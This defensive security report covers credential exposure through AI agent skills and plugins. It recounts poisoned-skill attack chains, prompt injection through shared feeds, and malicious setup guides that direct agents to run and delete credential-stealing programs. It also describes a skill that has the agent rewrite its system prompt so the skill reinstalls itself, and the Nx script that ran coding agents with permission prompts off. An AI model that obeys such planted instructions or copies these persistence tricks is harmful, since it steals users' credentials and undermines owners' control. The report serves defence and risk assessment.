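To find everything a credential exposes, the owner can list whatever it can reset, create or unlock, then do the same for each new item until nothing new turns up. The complete list is called a transitive closure.

Suppose the owner has limited every skill to the credentials it needs, and an attacker hijacks the inbox-sorting skill and copies its only credential, the mailbox token. The attacker searches old mail for the services the company uses and finds that it keeps its files with a separate storage company. The attacker then gets into the storage account by resetting its password and confirming the reset through the mailbox. One of the files, a guide for new employees, contains an API key for the company's customer database. The attacker copies the key, which works from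 any computer without a login.

The mail also shows that the accounting site lets people log in through an emailed link. The attacker requests one and gets a new session, which may last for weeks. Even if the owner revokes the mailbox token the next morning, an attack that began with one of the 14 necessary pairs leaves the attacker with a working storage password, API key and accounting session.

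A second login step could have stopped the attacker at the storage account if the service sent its codes to the owner's phone. Codes sent by email would have gone to the mailbox the attacker was already reading.

### Microsoft's poisoned-skill chain

Microsoft sets out how an attacker could use one skill to gain lasting control of an OpenClaw agent. It calls the sequence plausible and does not present it as an account of a particular incident, although attackers have published malicious skills in public registries. The chain has five steps:

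1. An attacker publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub, sometimes disguised as a useful tool, and promotes it in community channels.
2. A developer installs the skill because it seems to suit a task. In permissive set-ups, the agent may install it without anyone's approval.
3. The attacker uses the skill to reach tokens, cached credentials, settings and transcripts, along with the task files and schedules that shape later runs.
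4. The attacker uses the stolen tokens through the services' normal APIs, where the activity often looks like legitimate automation.
5. The attacker keeps control by changing the configuration, for example by adding a scheduled task, leaving a tool permanently approved or creating a new OAuth consent.

The new OAuth consent would be especially easy to miss. An attacker with a live browser session can approve their own application and receive a separate refresh token. The owner might replace every credential in the inventory and still leave that token working, because it was never on the laptop. The attacker's application would appear only on the service's list of connected applications.

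Microsoft also describes a variant that needs no malicious skill. An attacker can put instructions in a post on a shared feed that some agents read regularly. One post can reach many agents, though the danger is greatest for those with wide access and few checks on their actions.

In both versions, the agent handles code or text from strangers while holding working credentials. Microsoft therefore advises organisations to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials". To judge an installation, Microsoft looks at the tokens the agent uses, the tools it can use to make changes, and the ways changes can persist between runs.

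### The procurement scenario

The same problem can arise in a company that has never installed a skill from a public registry. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance includes an invented example about purchasing.

An organisation sets up an agent to handle procurement approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and it reviews those permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which allow the attacker to change contracts and approve payments without setting off alerts.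 The audit logs record these actions under the agent's trusted identity, which delays detection.

The organisation considered the tool low-risk because of its function. If it had assessed the tool's reach instead, it would have given the tool the same rating as the payment system, since the agent connected the two. The agencies call this an example of the confused deputy problem.

Trust between agents extends the attacker's reach further. If a payments agent accepts whatever the procurement agent approves, an attacker who controls the procurement agent also has some control over payments, even though no credential has passed between the two agents. In another scenario, from the guidance by ASD's ACSC and its partners, an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component in a customer-support agent. The agent relies on permission decisions that it saved at start-up, so the attacker can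 use account-management functions that should require a new check for each request. Because the organisation hasn't separated its agents properly, the attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

### When one skill does not expose everything

The figure of 96 pairs assumes ambient authority. Sandboxing, separate processes, narrow scopes and per-call approval can each bring the actual number below 96, but they block different routes.

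In a sandbox, a script can read only the files and variables the operator has made available. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local rights under Claude Code, although Claude Code now offers optional isolation. Any statement about a skill's reach therefore has to specify the set-up. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) describes a design that keeps the issuer keys outside the skill's container and sends every outbound connection through a proxy. A malicious script can't read those keys, but the skill's instructions can still steer the agent, so the proxy also limits where a task may send data.

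Removing a feature can work better than restricting it. SeClaw, a security-focused variant of OpenClaw, does not load plugins bundled with skills, so malicious plugins never succeeded on it, but its users lose that feature.

Running parts of the agent in separate processes helps only if it also separates the credentials. Skills in OpenClaw's host process share an environment, which can expose more than keys. OpenClaw used to fill this environment without a safety filter, so a value could change how the process behaved, according to OSV's *GHSA-82g8-464f-2mv7* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. NemoClaw runs the Gateway and the tools under separate user accounts, but this made little difference in Niu and colleagues' tests. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 51.7% of the time on NemoClaw and 53.5% on OpenClaw.

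The owner in the example could get more from separation by splitting the assistant into three agents, each with its own operating-system account and credentials:

| Agent | Skills | Credentials | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Inbox sorting, meeting scheduling, invoice filing, document search, daily summary | Mailbox, calendar, cloud files, team chat | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Development | Code review, release notes, server check | Code host, team chat, cloud computing key | 3 × 3 = 9 |
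| Everything else | Web research, travel booking, PDF forms, weather | Search API key, browser profile | 4 × 2 = 8 |

The total falls from 96 pairs to 37, of which 23 are surplus. The weather skill can no longer reach the mailbox or the cloud key, but it can still reach the browser profile and its registrar session. The owner should log out of the registrar in that profile.

Narrow scopes reduce what each pair allows, but not the number of pairs. If the calendar token permits only reading, a hijacked skill can see the owner's meetings but can't cancel them. A list of the skills an agent may use doesn't stop a skill on the list from using the shell to read other skills' keys. OpenClaw's *Skills* warns that such a list is "not a host shell authorization boundary".

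A system could instead enforce limits on each skill. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, proves that if a program can gain a right only by receiving it explicitly, no skill can gain more authority than it can reach through its declared capabilities. Bhardwaj says that OpenClaw, Anthropic's skills and MCP don't meet this condition. The proof also can't cover outside services, so a skill with legitimate access to the mailbox could stay within its declared capabilities and still reset the storage password.

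With per-call approval, a person confirms each action before the agent carries it out. For a single trusted user, OpenClaw by default runs commands on the host without asking, and its developers describe approvals as guardrails that don't replace isolation. Approval is most useful when the prompt shows the whole action, as it can for an email to a strange recipient. A request to run `forecast.py` shows the owner the script's name but not the files it will open.

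## What attacks and surveys of skills have found

Attackers were publishing malicious skills on ClawHub by late January 2026, and campaigns on GitHub and skills.sh followed. That year, several research teams each examined thousands of skills to find out how common the problem is. Their numbers are hard to compare because some are counts of malicious skills and others are counts of flawed ones, whose authors may only be careless. Download counts don't measure thefts, since one person can download a skill several times and never run the harmful part.

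### ClawHavoc on ClawHub

According to OpenSourceMalware, which keeps records of malicious packages, attackers published 28 malicious skills between January 27 and 29, 2026, and another 386 between January 31 and February 2. The skills posed as tools for automated cryptocurrency trading but installed infostealers on macOS and Windows. Infostealers are programs that collect saved passwords, keys and cookies and send them to an attacker. All the skills relied on the same server, which suggests that one group ran the operation.

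The security company Koi (2026) found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub, and called the campaign ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent named Alex, which the researcher Oren Yomtov had set up to help with the work, narrates Koi's report.

Many of the skills used a trick known as ClickFix, in which official-looking instructions persuade someone to run a harmful command as if it were routine setup. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* explains that long documentation helped hide these commands, even from experienced users. On Macs, the commands installed versions of Atomic Stealer, which took browser data, SSH keys, Telegram data and the contents of Keychain, Apple's password store. Some skills also opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

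The campaign reached SkillsMP as well as ClawHub. Chen and colleagues, who studied SkillsMP, found a skill there called bybit-trading that downloaded its malicious script from the server OpenSourceMalware had identified. The script showed a fake macOS password prompt and watched the clipboard for keys. After someone reported the skill, the maintainers banned its publisher, but copies of the code kept spreading. Chen and colleagues traced one malicious payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names, so searching for a bad skill by name would miss most such copies.

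Reports give three totals for ClawHavoc, which shouldn't be added together. Koi raised its count from 341 to 824 on February 16, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7%. The highest total, 1,184, comes from VPNCentral, which appears to rely on the Chinese security company Antiy. That total covers packages linked to 12 publisher accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. VPNCentral dates it to February 5, before Koi's 824, so later growth can't explain the difference and the two teams must have counted differently.

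None of the three figures is a count of victims. VPNCentral reports that many of the skills stayed available after the first removals and had thousands of downloads.

### The look-alikes on skills.sh

In the campaign that Zenity reported in August 2026, the agents themselves ran the malicious command, so the attack depended less on tricking people. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes fake versions of skills for two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. On July 2, someone using the name karli-paperclip registered a web domain and a GitHub organisation that resembled Paperclip's own, then copied the project's entire source code.

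The copied skills were harmless at first. They had installs listed on skills.sh by July 5, but the attacker didn't poison them until July 11, when a malicious setup guide appeared in seven of the project's folders. The skills reached eighth place on the site's trending list that day.

The attacker exploited the way agents load skills in stages. Each SKILL.md described a legitimate task and told the agent to open the setup guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. The guide then told the agent to download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. It also described the attacker's copy of Paperclip as the only supported version and warned agents not to use the real package. Some skills contained no malicious command but referred the agent to another skill in the family, which led to the setup guide.

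The program searched 127 fixed locations for credentials on macOS and Linux, and 108 on Windows. Its targets included SSH keys, cloud logins, GitHub tokens, database passwords, shell start-up files and the `.env` files in projects. It sent whatever it found to the attacker in one message, along with details of the machine.

On the laptop in the example, the program would have copied the cloud computing key from `~/.aws/credentials`. The list Zenity Labs published has no paths inside `~/.openclaw` and no browser profiles, so an agent running the program from its default workspace would probably not have exposed the other seven credentials. But the setup guide fetched a new copy of the program each time, so the attacker could have added those paths at any time.

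By August 2, the install counters for the whole family of skills added up to more than 1.7 million. Zenity says it doesn't know how many unique victims there were, and the total is a poor guide to that number. The site counts installs rather than people, and Zenity added together the counters of skills that came from the same repository and referred to one another. Some installs happened before July 11, when the skills were still clean. Even a poisoned copy might do nothing for months if nobody asked the agent to set up Paperclip.

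The same attacker also uploaded two packages to PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Other researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, but the poisoned skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks. After Zenity contacted Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the companies removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours. Copies may remain in other repositories and on users' machines.

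Zenity (2026) reported finding dozens of malicious skills in public registries, including some designed to change an agent's configuration. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes one with instructions for the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. Another replaced Claude's built-in tool for creating skills with a copy, without telling the user. Zenity sells security products for agents and launched a free skill-testing service at the same time, so it benefits from attention to the problem. Its account of the Paperclip skills is still strong evidence, because it includes the malicious code, dates and file names that other researchers can check.

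### The fake Claude Code plugins

On November 26, 2026, AIR Security reported a campaign it named TrojanPony. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes AIR's findings in detail. Since July, an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins for coding agents, with names such as ponytail-improved and agents-council. The copies worked like the originals, so users had little reason to suspect them.

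Installing or using one of these copies started a renamed but genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. The updater loaded a malicious library that the attacker had put in the same folder. The library set Microsoft Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program, to ignore certain folders, and then installed a trojan called MopsStealer. The trojan could survive a restart and download further modules, including one that stole credentials.

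AIR counted 487 public repositories that contained the malicious files. This total covers more than skills:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Forks, or copies, of the malicious skills | 413 |
| Fake PC version of the game GTA VI, with its forks | 51 |
| Real projects that the attacker altered | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 |

ThreatRoundup does not estimate how many computers were infected. AIR concluded that bots had made 50 forks of the fake game, so even the number of forks is a poor guide to how many people were interested in it.

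The 20 altered projects all belonged to one developer, and one had 3,300 stars on GitHub. The attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add the malicious files and an automated workflow that sent the projects' build secrets to a Telegram chat, so one stolen credential gave the attacker a way to collect others. The account doesn't include how the attacker got the token, which could have come from a fake skill, another infection or some other source.

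Three days after AIR's report, skills.sh still listed the fake ponytail skill with passing results from three security scanners, according to Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*.

Attackers have used similar fakes for MCP servers. The security company Island found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. That wave peaked in April 2026. The repositories delivered an infostealer called StealC, which takes credentials and active login sessions. Island also reports more than 14 million downloads, but that figure covers the whole operation, most of which had nothing to do with agents. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes a newer group of fakes, reported in December, that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. Their malware started before the agent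 called any tool, so checking each tool call would have been too late.

### Three thefts from 2025

Reports of malicious skills usually describe what the code tries to steal, but seldom what attackers then do with it. Three incidents from 2025 show more of what happens after the theft, although none began with a skill. Anthropic only introduced skills to Claude Code in October of that year.

In the first attack, on August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of packages from Nx, a popular set of tools for building software, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. They had stolen a publishing token by exploiting a flaw in an automated workflow in Nx's GitHub repository. When installed, the packages ran a script that searched for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. If the victim had a coding agent such as Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI, the script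 also started it with permission prompts turned off and instructed it to look for valuable files. The script then posted the results in public repositories on the victims' GitHub accounts, with "s1ngularity-repository" in the repository names.

The packages were available for just over five hours. The cloud-security company Wiz estimated that this first stage affected 1,700 users and leaked more than 2,000 distinct secrets. Within days, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make about 6,700 private repositories public, across some 480 accounts. The best-documented misuse of the stolen credentials was limited to GitHub.

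Someone unconnected with the email service Postmark published postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send mail through Postmark. The first 15 versions worked as users expected. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added a line of code that blind-copied every message to an outside address. Because the server already had permission to send mail, the attacker could collect password resets, invoices and anything else sent through it without stealing a credential.

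Koi Security, which found the change, estimated that it affected about 300 organisations. It assumed that a fifth of the roughly 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use. If the true share were 5%, the estimate would fall to 75.

In 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Salesloft Drift, a hosted AI chat tool for sales websites. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce and other services, and Drift kept the resulting tokens. The attackers got into the GitHub account of Salesloft, Drift's owner, between March and June, then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. From August 8 to 18, they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were affected.

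The attackers searched the Salesforce data for more credentials, including Amazon keys and passwords. They also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts. The infrastructure company Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data. It replaced all of them and reported no sign of misuse.

A customer could have lost its data even if its own computers were secure and nobody there had installed anything malicious or clicked on a bad link, because the tokens were somewhere the customer couldn't inspect.

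| Incident | Entry point | Published scale | Known use of stolen access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Malicious npm packages | About 1,700 users in the first stage | Attackers exposed about 6,700 private repositories |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Tokens held by a hosted service | More than 700 organisations | Attackers copied Salesforce data and some Google mail |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Update to an MCP server | About 300 organisations, estimated from downloads | The server sent copies of emails to an outside address |
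| ClawHavoc, early 2026 | Fake skills on ClawHub | 341, 824 or 1,184 skills or packages, depending on the count | No reliable figure |
| Paperclip look-alikes, July 2026 | Copied skills that later turned malicious | 1.7 million installs; victims unknown | No reliable figure |
| TrojanPony, July to November 2026 | Fake skills, plugins and other software | 487 repositories; victims unknown | Attackers altered 20 projects with a stolen token of unknown origin |

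The public record doesn't show how often a malicious skill has led to confirmed misuse of accounts at several services. The closest case is the Salesloft Drift breach, which affected both Salesforce and Google accounts but involved no skill. Researchers who run a skill in a test environment can watch it send out a key, but they can't see who later uses a real victim's key. The victim may not be able to trace the misuse either, particularly if the same key was in several places. The lack of confirmed cases therefore isn't good evidence that such misuse is rare.

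### Surveys of malicious skills

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey that checked each suspect skill in detail. In January 2026, the team collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, two sites that index public GitHub repositories. They searched the code for suspicious patterns and had a language model, GPT-5.2, check the written instructions, which produced 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in a container stocked with fake keys and recorded its file access and network connections. Two researchers reviewed by hand the 762 candidates that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious.

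Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security-testing programs, that have good reasons to handle secrets. A scanner that stopped at the first stage would have flagged 27 skills for each one the researchers eventually confirmed.

Of the 157 malicious skills, 107 tried to steal credentials. Some looked for developers' tokens for Anthropic's models and GitHub. A skill called math-calculator hid a reverse shell in its script. Another, called email, secretly copied every message to the attacker, much as postmark-mcp had done. A single actor, who impersonated well-known brands, was behind 54.1% of the malicious skills.

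Liu and colleagues describe 157 as a lower bound. The test ran each skill for no more than 60 seconds at a time, so it would have missed an attack that waited longer. To estimate how many they had missed, they examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. About 1.9% of these were attacks that needed several sessions to work, which would mean roughly 80 such attacks across all 4,130. Another 93.2% contained triggers that the test hadn't set off. Such triggers aren't necessarily malicious, but if a tenth of them were, the true total would be several times 157.

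A few weeks later, Chen and colleagues, whose team includes several of the same researchers, used a similar process on a random sample of 17,022 skills from a February 12 snapshot of SkillsMP. They ran the suspicious ones with Claude Code for up to two minutes at a time, both under normal conditions and under attempted prompt injection, and confirmed 83 as malicious, or 0.49% of the sample. The earlier survey had found 136 malicious skills among 73,193 from the same marketplace, or 0.19%.

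The newer survey may have found a higher rate because its tests ran longer, or because SkillsMP had picked up more malicious skills in the meantime. The sample included bybit-trading, so at least some malware from the ClawHub wave had reached it. The published figures don't separate these causes.

The security company Snyk studied 3,984 skills and found at least one security flaw in 1,467 of them, or about 37% (Snyk, 2026). A skill can have such a flaw without any intent to harm. In Snyk's technical report, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) found at least one critical security problem in 13.4% of the skills, or about 534, and confirmed 76 malicious payloads. People often misquote these results, and the headline of Snyk (2026) itself announces "1467 Malicious Payloads", about 19 times the confirmed number.

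Snyk also describes the source of the skills inconsistently. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* lists ClawHub and skills.sh as the sources, while Snyk's separate study of leaks describes the same number of skills as the whole of ClawHub. Snyk's rates are therefore useful for judging the scale of the problem, but not for comparing the two registries.

Other figures have similar limits. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an estimate by another company, Bitdefender, that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks carried malicious payloads. That estimate covers a short period when attackers were flooding a small registry. Unit 42 also compared skills' descriptions with their actual behaviour. Most didn't match, usually because of sloppy documentation. In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions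 from Reviewers* (2026) drew on 35,878 skills that its malware-scanning service had received. Such a collection is useful for finding new tricks, but it isn't a random sample of any registry.

### Surveys of careless skills

Skills that leak credentials by accident are more common than skills confirmed to steal them. Chen and colleagues found 520 leaking skills in their sample, and 437 of them leaked credentials by accident. Most of those printed secrets to their output, as google-workspace did.

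Printing values for debugging accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in careless skills (73.5%), or 59% of the 1,708 issues in careless and malicious skills combined. The practice affected 352 skills, about 2% of the sample.

Developers had also written passwords or keys directly into the files of 107 skills, some of which also printed secrets. In 72% of these cases, the developer's notes on GitHub showed signs of help from an AI coding tool. Chen and colleagues suggest that such tools spread bad habits, but the percentage alone doesn't establish this, because developers of skills without this fault may use AI tools just as often.

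Deleting a key from a skill's files doesn't remove it from other people's copies, so the developer also has to revoke it. After developers removed credentials from their own repositories, Chen and colleagues still found the same credentials in more than 50 independent forks.

Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) found that 283 of 3,984 skills, or 7.1%, contained instructions for agents to handle secrets unsafely. Snyk states that these skills are not active malware. Chen and colleagues classed a smaller share of their sample, 2.6%, as careless, but they required a leak in testing or a credential written into the skill itself, whereas Snyk counted unsafe instructions.

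Some of the instructions would put sensitive information into an agent's context. A skill called buy-anything has the agent ask for a credit card number and security code, then put both into a command. The skill includes an assurance to users that its service never sees the card details, but the company providing the language model does. If the user agrees, the agent also saves the full card details in its memory for the next purchase.

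Another skill, moltyverse-email, tells the agent to give the user an inbox link that contains the API key, which leaves the key in the chat history. A third, prompt-log, exports old chats without removing secrets. Someone who used all three skills could end up with a card number in memory and a working key in an exported text file, even though none of the skills steals anything.

Malicious skills can collect keys that careless skills have exposed. Snyk reports that the malware clawdhub1 specifically looked for the memory files where some skills tell agents to store keys. An inventory of an agent's credentials should therefore cover anything a skill has told the agent to remember.

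### The chance that one of 12 skills is malicious

The assistant in the example has 12 skills. If each came at random from a registry where a share p of skills is malicious, the chance that all 12 are clean would be (1 − p)¹², so the chance that at least one is malicious would be 1 − (1 − p)¹².

| Source, all from 2026 | Malicious skills | Share | Chance of at least one among 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
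| Liu and colleagues, two indexes, January | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% | 1.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, SkillsMP, February | 83 of 17,022 | 0.49% | 5.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, published in February | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% | 21% |
| Koi, ClawHub, updated count in February | 824 of about 10,700 | 7.7% | 62% |
| Koi, ClawHub, first count | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% | 78% |

The calculation for Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assumes that each of the 76 payloads was in a different skill.

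The chances range from 1.9% to 78% partly because the registries differ. SkillsMP and skills.rest index public GitHub repositories, which include many skills that people wrote for their own projects. ClawHub was new and small enough that a few hundred uploads could make up a large share of it, and anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there.

The counts also depend on the standard of proof. Liu and colleagues confirmed a skill as malicious only after it had misbehaved in a test and two people had agreed on the result, so they probably missed some. A team that recognises a campaign by its shared server or repeated text can count hundreds of near-identical skills without running each one. Timing may explain some of the gap between Snyk's and Koi's counts, since ClawHub was removing malicious skills during the same weeks.

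A single attacker can also raise the measured rate considerably. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found. Without that actor, the total would be about 72, and the chance that at least one of 12 randomly chosen skills is malicious would be about 0.9% instead of 1.9%.

However, people choose skills by searching for a task, looking at what is trending and following recommendations, rather than at random. Suppose an owner installs 10 skills from publishers they have good reason to trust, all of them clean, and two unknown ones from ClawHub. Koi's first count gives a 22% chance that at least one of those two is malicious, compared with 78% for 12 random picks. Someone looking for a cryptocurrency trading tool in the same week would have faced a much higher risk per skill, because attackers were disguising their skills as such tools.

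Popularity isn't reliable protection, since the Paperclip look-alikes reached the trending list. The risks of skills from the same publisher aren't independent, because an attacker who steals the publisher's account can compromise them all.

These percentages describe a set of skills at one moment, so they can't replace the 1% yearly chance of compromise assumed earlier for each skill. To estimate a yearly risk, researchers would need to follow the same skills over time and record how many turned malicious. A survey on July 5 would have counted the Paperclip look-alikes as clean because the attacker didn't poison them until six days later.

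## Deciding where an agent may run and with which accounts

An owner can't be sure that 12 skills are all clean or will stay clean. But the owner can limit in advance what a bad skill would get access to, by choosing the machine the agent runs on and the accounts it uses.

In February 2026, Microsoft said OpenClaw should be treated as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and kept off standard personal and work computers. It recommended that anyone who has to evaluate OpenClaw use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer. It also said the agent should have its own credentials, without administrator rights, and work only with non-sensitive data. Microsoft expects an agent that reads outside content and installs extensions to process something malicious eventually, so it advises operators to prioritize containment and recovery rather than rely on prevention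 alone.

### What follows from each half of the rule

A skill's script is untrusted code that may be malware, so it shouldn't run on a machine where the owner keeps other files, and the owner should be able to wipe that machine without losing anything important. In the attack chain Microsoft describes, the attacker keeps control through small configuration changes. These are easy to miss in a clean-up, but deleting the whole machine removes them.

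The "persistent credentials" half concerns accounts that exist outside the virtual machine. If an attacker has already copied a refresh token, the mail provider will still accept it after the machine is deleted. Limiting this risk therefore requires accounts created just for the agent, regular replacement of its keys, and data whose leak the owner could tolerate.

Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one is useful. If the owner replaces a key every 30 days, a thief who copies it on a random day can use it for 15 days on average. But if the malicious skill is still installed, it can copy the new key too. After a compromise, the owner should revoke the old keys at once and put new ones only on a rebuilt machine.

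### The minimum setup, step by step

Microsoft gives five baseline measures for people who still want to run OpenClaw, and recommends limits on outbound traffic separately. An owner could carry out all six in this order:

1. Set up a virtual machine or spare computer that nobody uses for daily work, and treat it as disposable.
2. Create accounts, tokens and sets of data that exist only for the agent.
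3. Limit outbound connections to the destinations that the agent's work requires.
4. Back up the agent's working state so that a rebuild is quick.
5. Regularly check the agent's saved instructions for new standing rules, newly trusted sources and changes in behaviour.
6. Reinstall from time to time, and rebuild immediately if the agent behaves strangely.

The first step should be a fresh installation, because copying the old `~/.openclaw` folder to the new machine would bring most of the old credentials with it.

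According to Microsoft, backing up only `~/.openclaw/workspace` preserves the agent's working state without its credentials, although the copy may still include keys that a skill has saved in the agent's memory. The workspace also holds installed skills, so after an attack the owner needs a backup made before the malicious skill was installed. Restoring a later one could bring back the skill and any instructions it planted.

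IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), guidance on OpenClaw from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends rebuilding cloud machines from a clean image instead of restarting them. It adds that recovery may also have to cover outside storage and connected services, because an agent can leave changes there that survive a rebuild.

### What each kind of isolation keeps from a skill

The table assumes that the whole runtime is inside the boundary and that the skill's script has no administrator rights outside it.

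| Where the agent runs | What a skill's script can't normally reach | What it can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account on the owner's computer | The owner's private files, environment variables and browser profiles | Files open to every account, services running on the computer, the local network |
| Container | Host folders that the operator hasn't shared with it | Shared folders, any network the operator allows |
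| Virtual machine | The host's files and running programs | Shared folders, a shared clipboard, any network the operator allows |
| Separate device | Everything stored on the owner's computer | Files synced to the device, the local network |

In all four cases, a skill can still reach the accounts that the owner has connected to the agent.

The main difference between a container and a virtual machine is that containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, while a virtual machine has its own. A flaw in the shared kernel may let a program escape its container. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, which compares ways of isolating Claude Code, describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among the options it covers. IMDA warns that neither containers nor virtual machines may be enough on their own. Its reason, the shared kernel, applies only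 to containers, but the extra safeguards it recommends, such as limits on outbound traffic and separate identities, are needed with virtual machines too, because a skill inside one can still misuse the agent's accounts.

OpenClaw's built-in sandbox isolates less than any option in the table, because it contains only the agent's tools and leaves the Gateway on the host. It is also off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. When an operator turns it on with the standard Docker settings, scripts run in a separate workspace without network access or the host's environment variables. By default, OpenClaw also blocks sharing folders such as `~/.aws` and `~/.ssh` with the container. These settings would keep the weather script from reading the laptop's cloud key.

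They would also stop the script from fetching a forecast. If the owner turns on the network to fix this, the script can send out anything it finds in the container. Skills that need API keys cause a similar problem. The operator can add keys to the container's environment, but by default each agent has one container, so every skill that runs there can read all the keys.

The sandbox also doesn't contain plugins, because they load into the Gateway. The `non-main` setting leaves the agent's main session outside the sandbox, and a person using the assistant alone may do most of their work in that session. OpenClaw describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary".

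Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) run outside it, directly on the computer. To restrict these too, a developer can run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. Even then, a session that can write to Claude Code's configuration files may be able to add a hook that runs without restrictions the next time someone starts Claude Code outside that environment.

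### Limits on outbound traffic

A malicious script that steals credentials has to send them somewhere. The Paperclip look-alikes also had to download their program first, and that download would probably have failed on a machine that could connect only to a short list of approved services.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends this approach in interim advice from August 2026. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organisations should deny network access by default where possible and permit only the connections an agent needs. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from unrestricted access to no external access, where the language model runs locally. An assistant that handles email can work at a level between these two, because it needs some external access but not unrestricted access.

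The assistant in the example would need to reach its model provider, the mail, calendar, storage and chat services, the code host, the search service and a weather service. The web-research skill doesn't fit this list because it has to open pages on any site. The owner could move that skill to a separate agent with no access to the company's accounts.

Stolen data can still leave through approved services. In the Nx attack, the script posted what it found to repositories on GitHub, which any company using GitHub for code review would have to allow. A misled agent can also email the data out. Anthropic warns that whatever an agent can read can still leak from any form of isolation that allows outbound traffic.

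A proxy, a program that all the agent's traffic passes through, can apply finer rules than a firewall. IMDA prefers proxies because they can inspect requests, limit how many the agent makes and keep a record. The NCSC suggests using proxies to require human approval for connections outside the agreed limits. But a proxy can only tell the company's own GitHub repository from an attacker's if it decrypts requests, and that takes more work to set up.

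These limits should be set somewhere the agent can't change them, such as the router, the host computer or the cloud provider's network settings. A firewall inside the virtual machine is of little use if a skill can get administrator rights there. IMDA also advises testing the limits by attempting forbidden actions, because systems don't always enforce the rules an operator has written. From inside the virtual machine, the owner can check that attempts to open an unapproved website, the router's settings page and a shared folder on another computer all fail.

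### An isolated machine with the owner's real mailbox

Suppose the owner in the example installs OpenClaw on a new virtual machine with the same 12 skills. The cloud computing key and the old browser profile stay on the laptop. The owner then reconnects the other six credentials: the mailbox, calendar, cloud files, team chat, code host and search key.

The number of skill-credential pairs falls from 96 to 72 (12 × 6). The skills need 12 of those pairs, so 60 are unnecessary. Server check and travel booking also stop working until the owner gives them a new key and a new login.

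An attacker who compromises the weather skill can no longer copy the cloud key or use the open session at the domain registrar. But the attacker can still reach the mailbox and use it to get into the accounting site, and into the registrar too if it resets passwords by email without a second check. Much of the business is therefore as exposed as before, even though the virtual machine has protected the laptop.

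Outbound limits don't solve this, because the mail provider has to be on the approved list.

Giving the assistant a separate mailbox helps much more. The owner can set a rule that forwards invoices and meeting requests to it, while password-reset messages go only to the owner's address. The rule has to select particular senders or subjects, because forwarding everything would include the resets. The owner can also share the calendar and one folder of files with the assistant's account.

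The number of pairs doesn't change, but each credential now gives access to less. An attacker who takes over the assistant's mailbox can read the forwarded invoices and write to clients from an address they may trust. To recover, the owner can close that mailbox without losing their own.

### Who can share an agent

OpenClaw's *Security* used to assume that each Gateway had one trusted operator, who used it as a personal assistant. The current version (OpenClaw) also allows a team whose members trust each other to share a Gateway. People who don't trust each other still need separate Gateways and credentials, and ideally separate operating-system accounts or computers.

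Anyone who can message an agent can use its tools. If the owner adds the agent to a company chat channel that includes an outside contractor, the contractor may be able to ask it for invoices. OpenClaw lets operators assign roles to teammates but describes these roles as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation".

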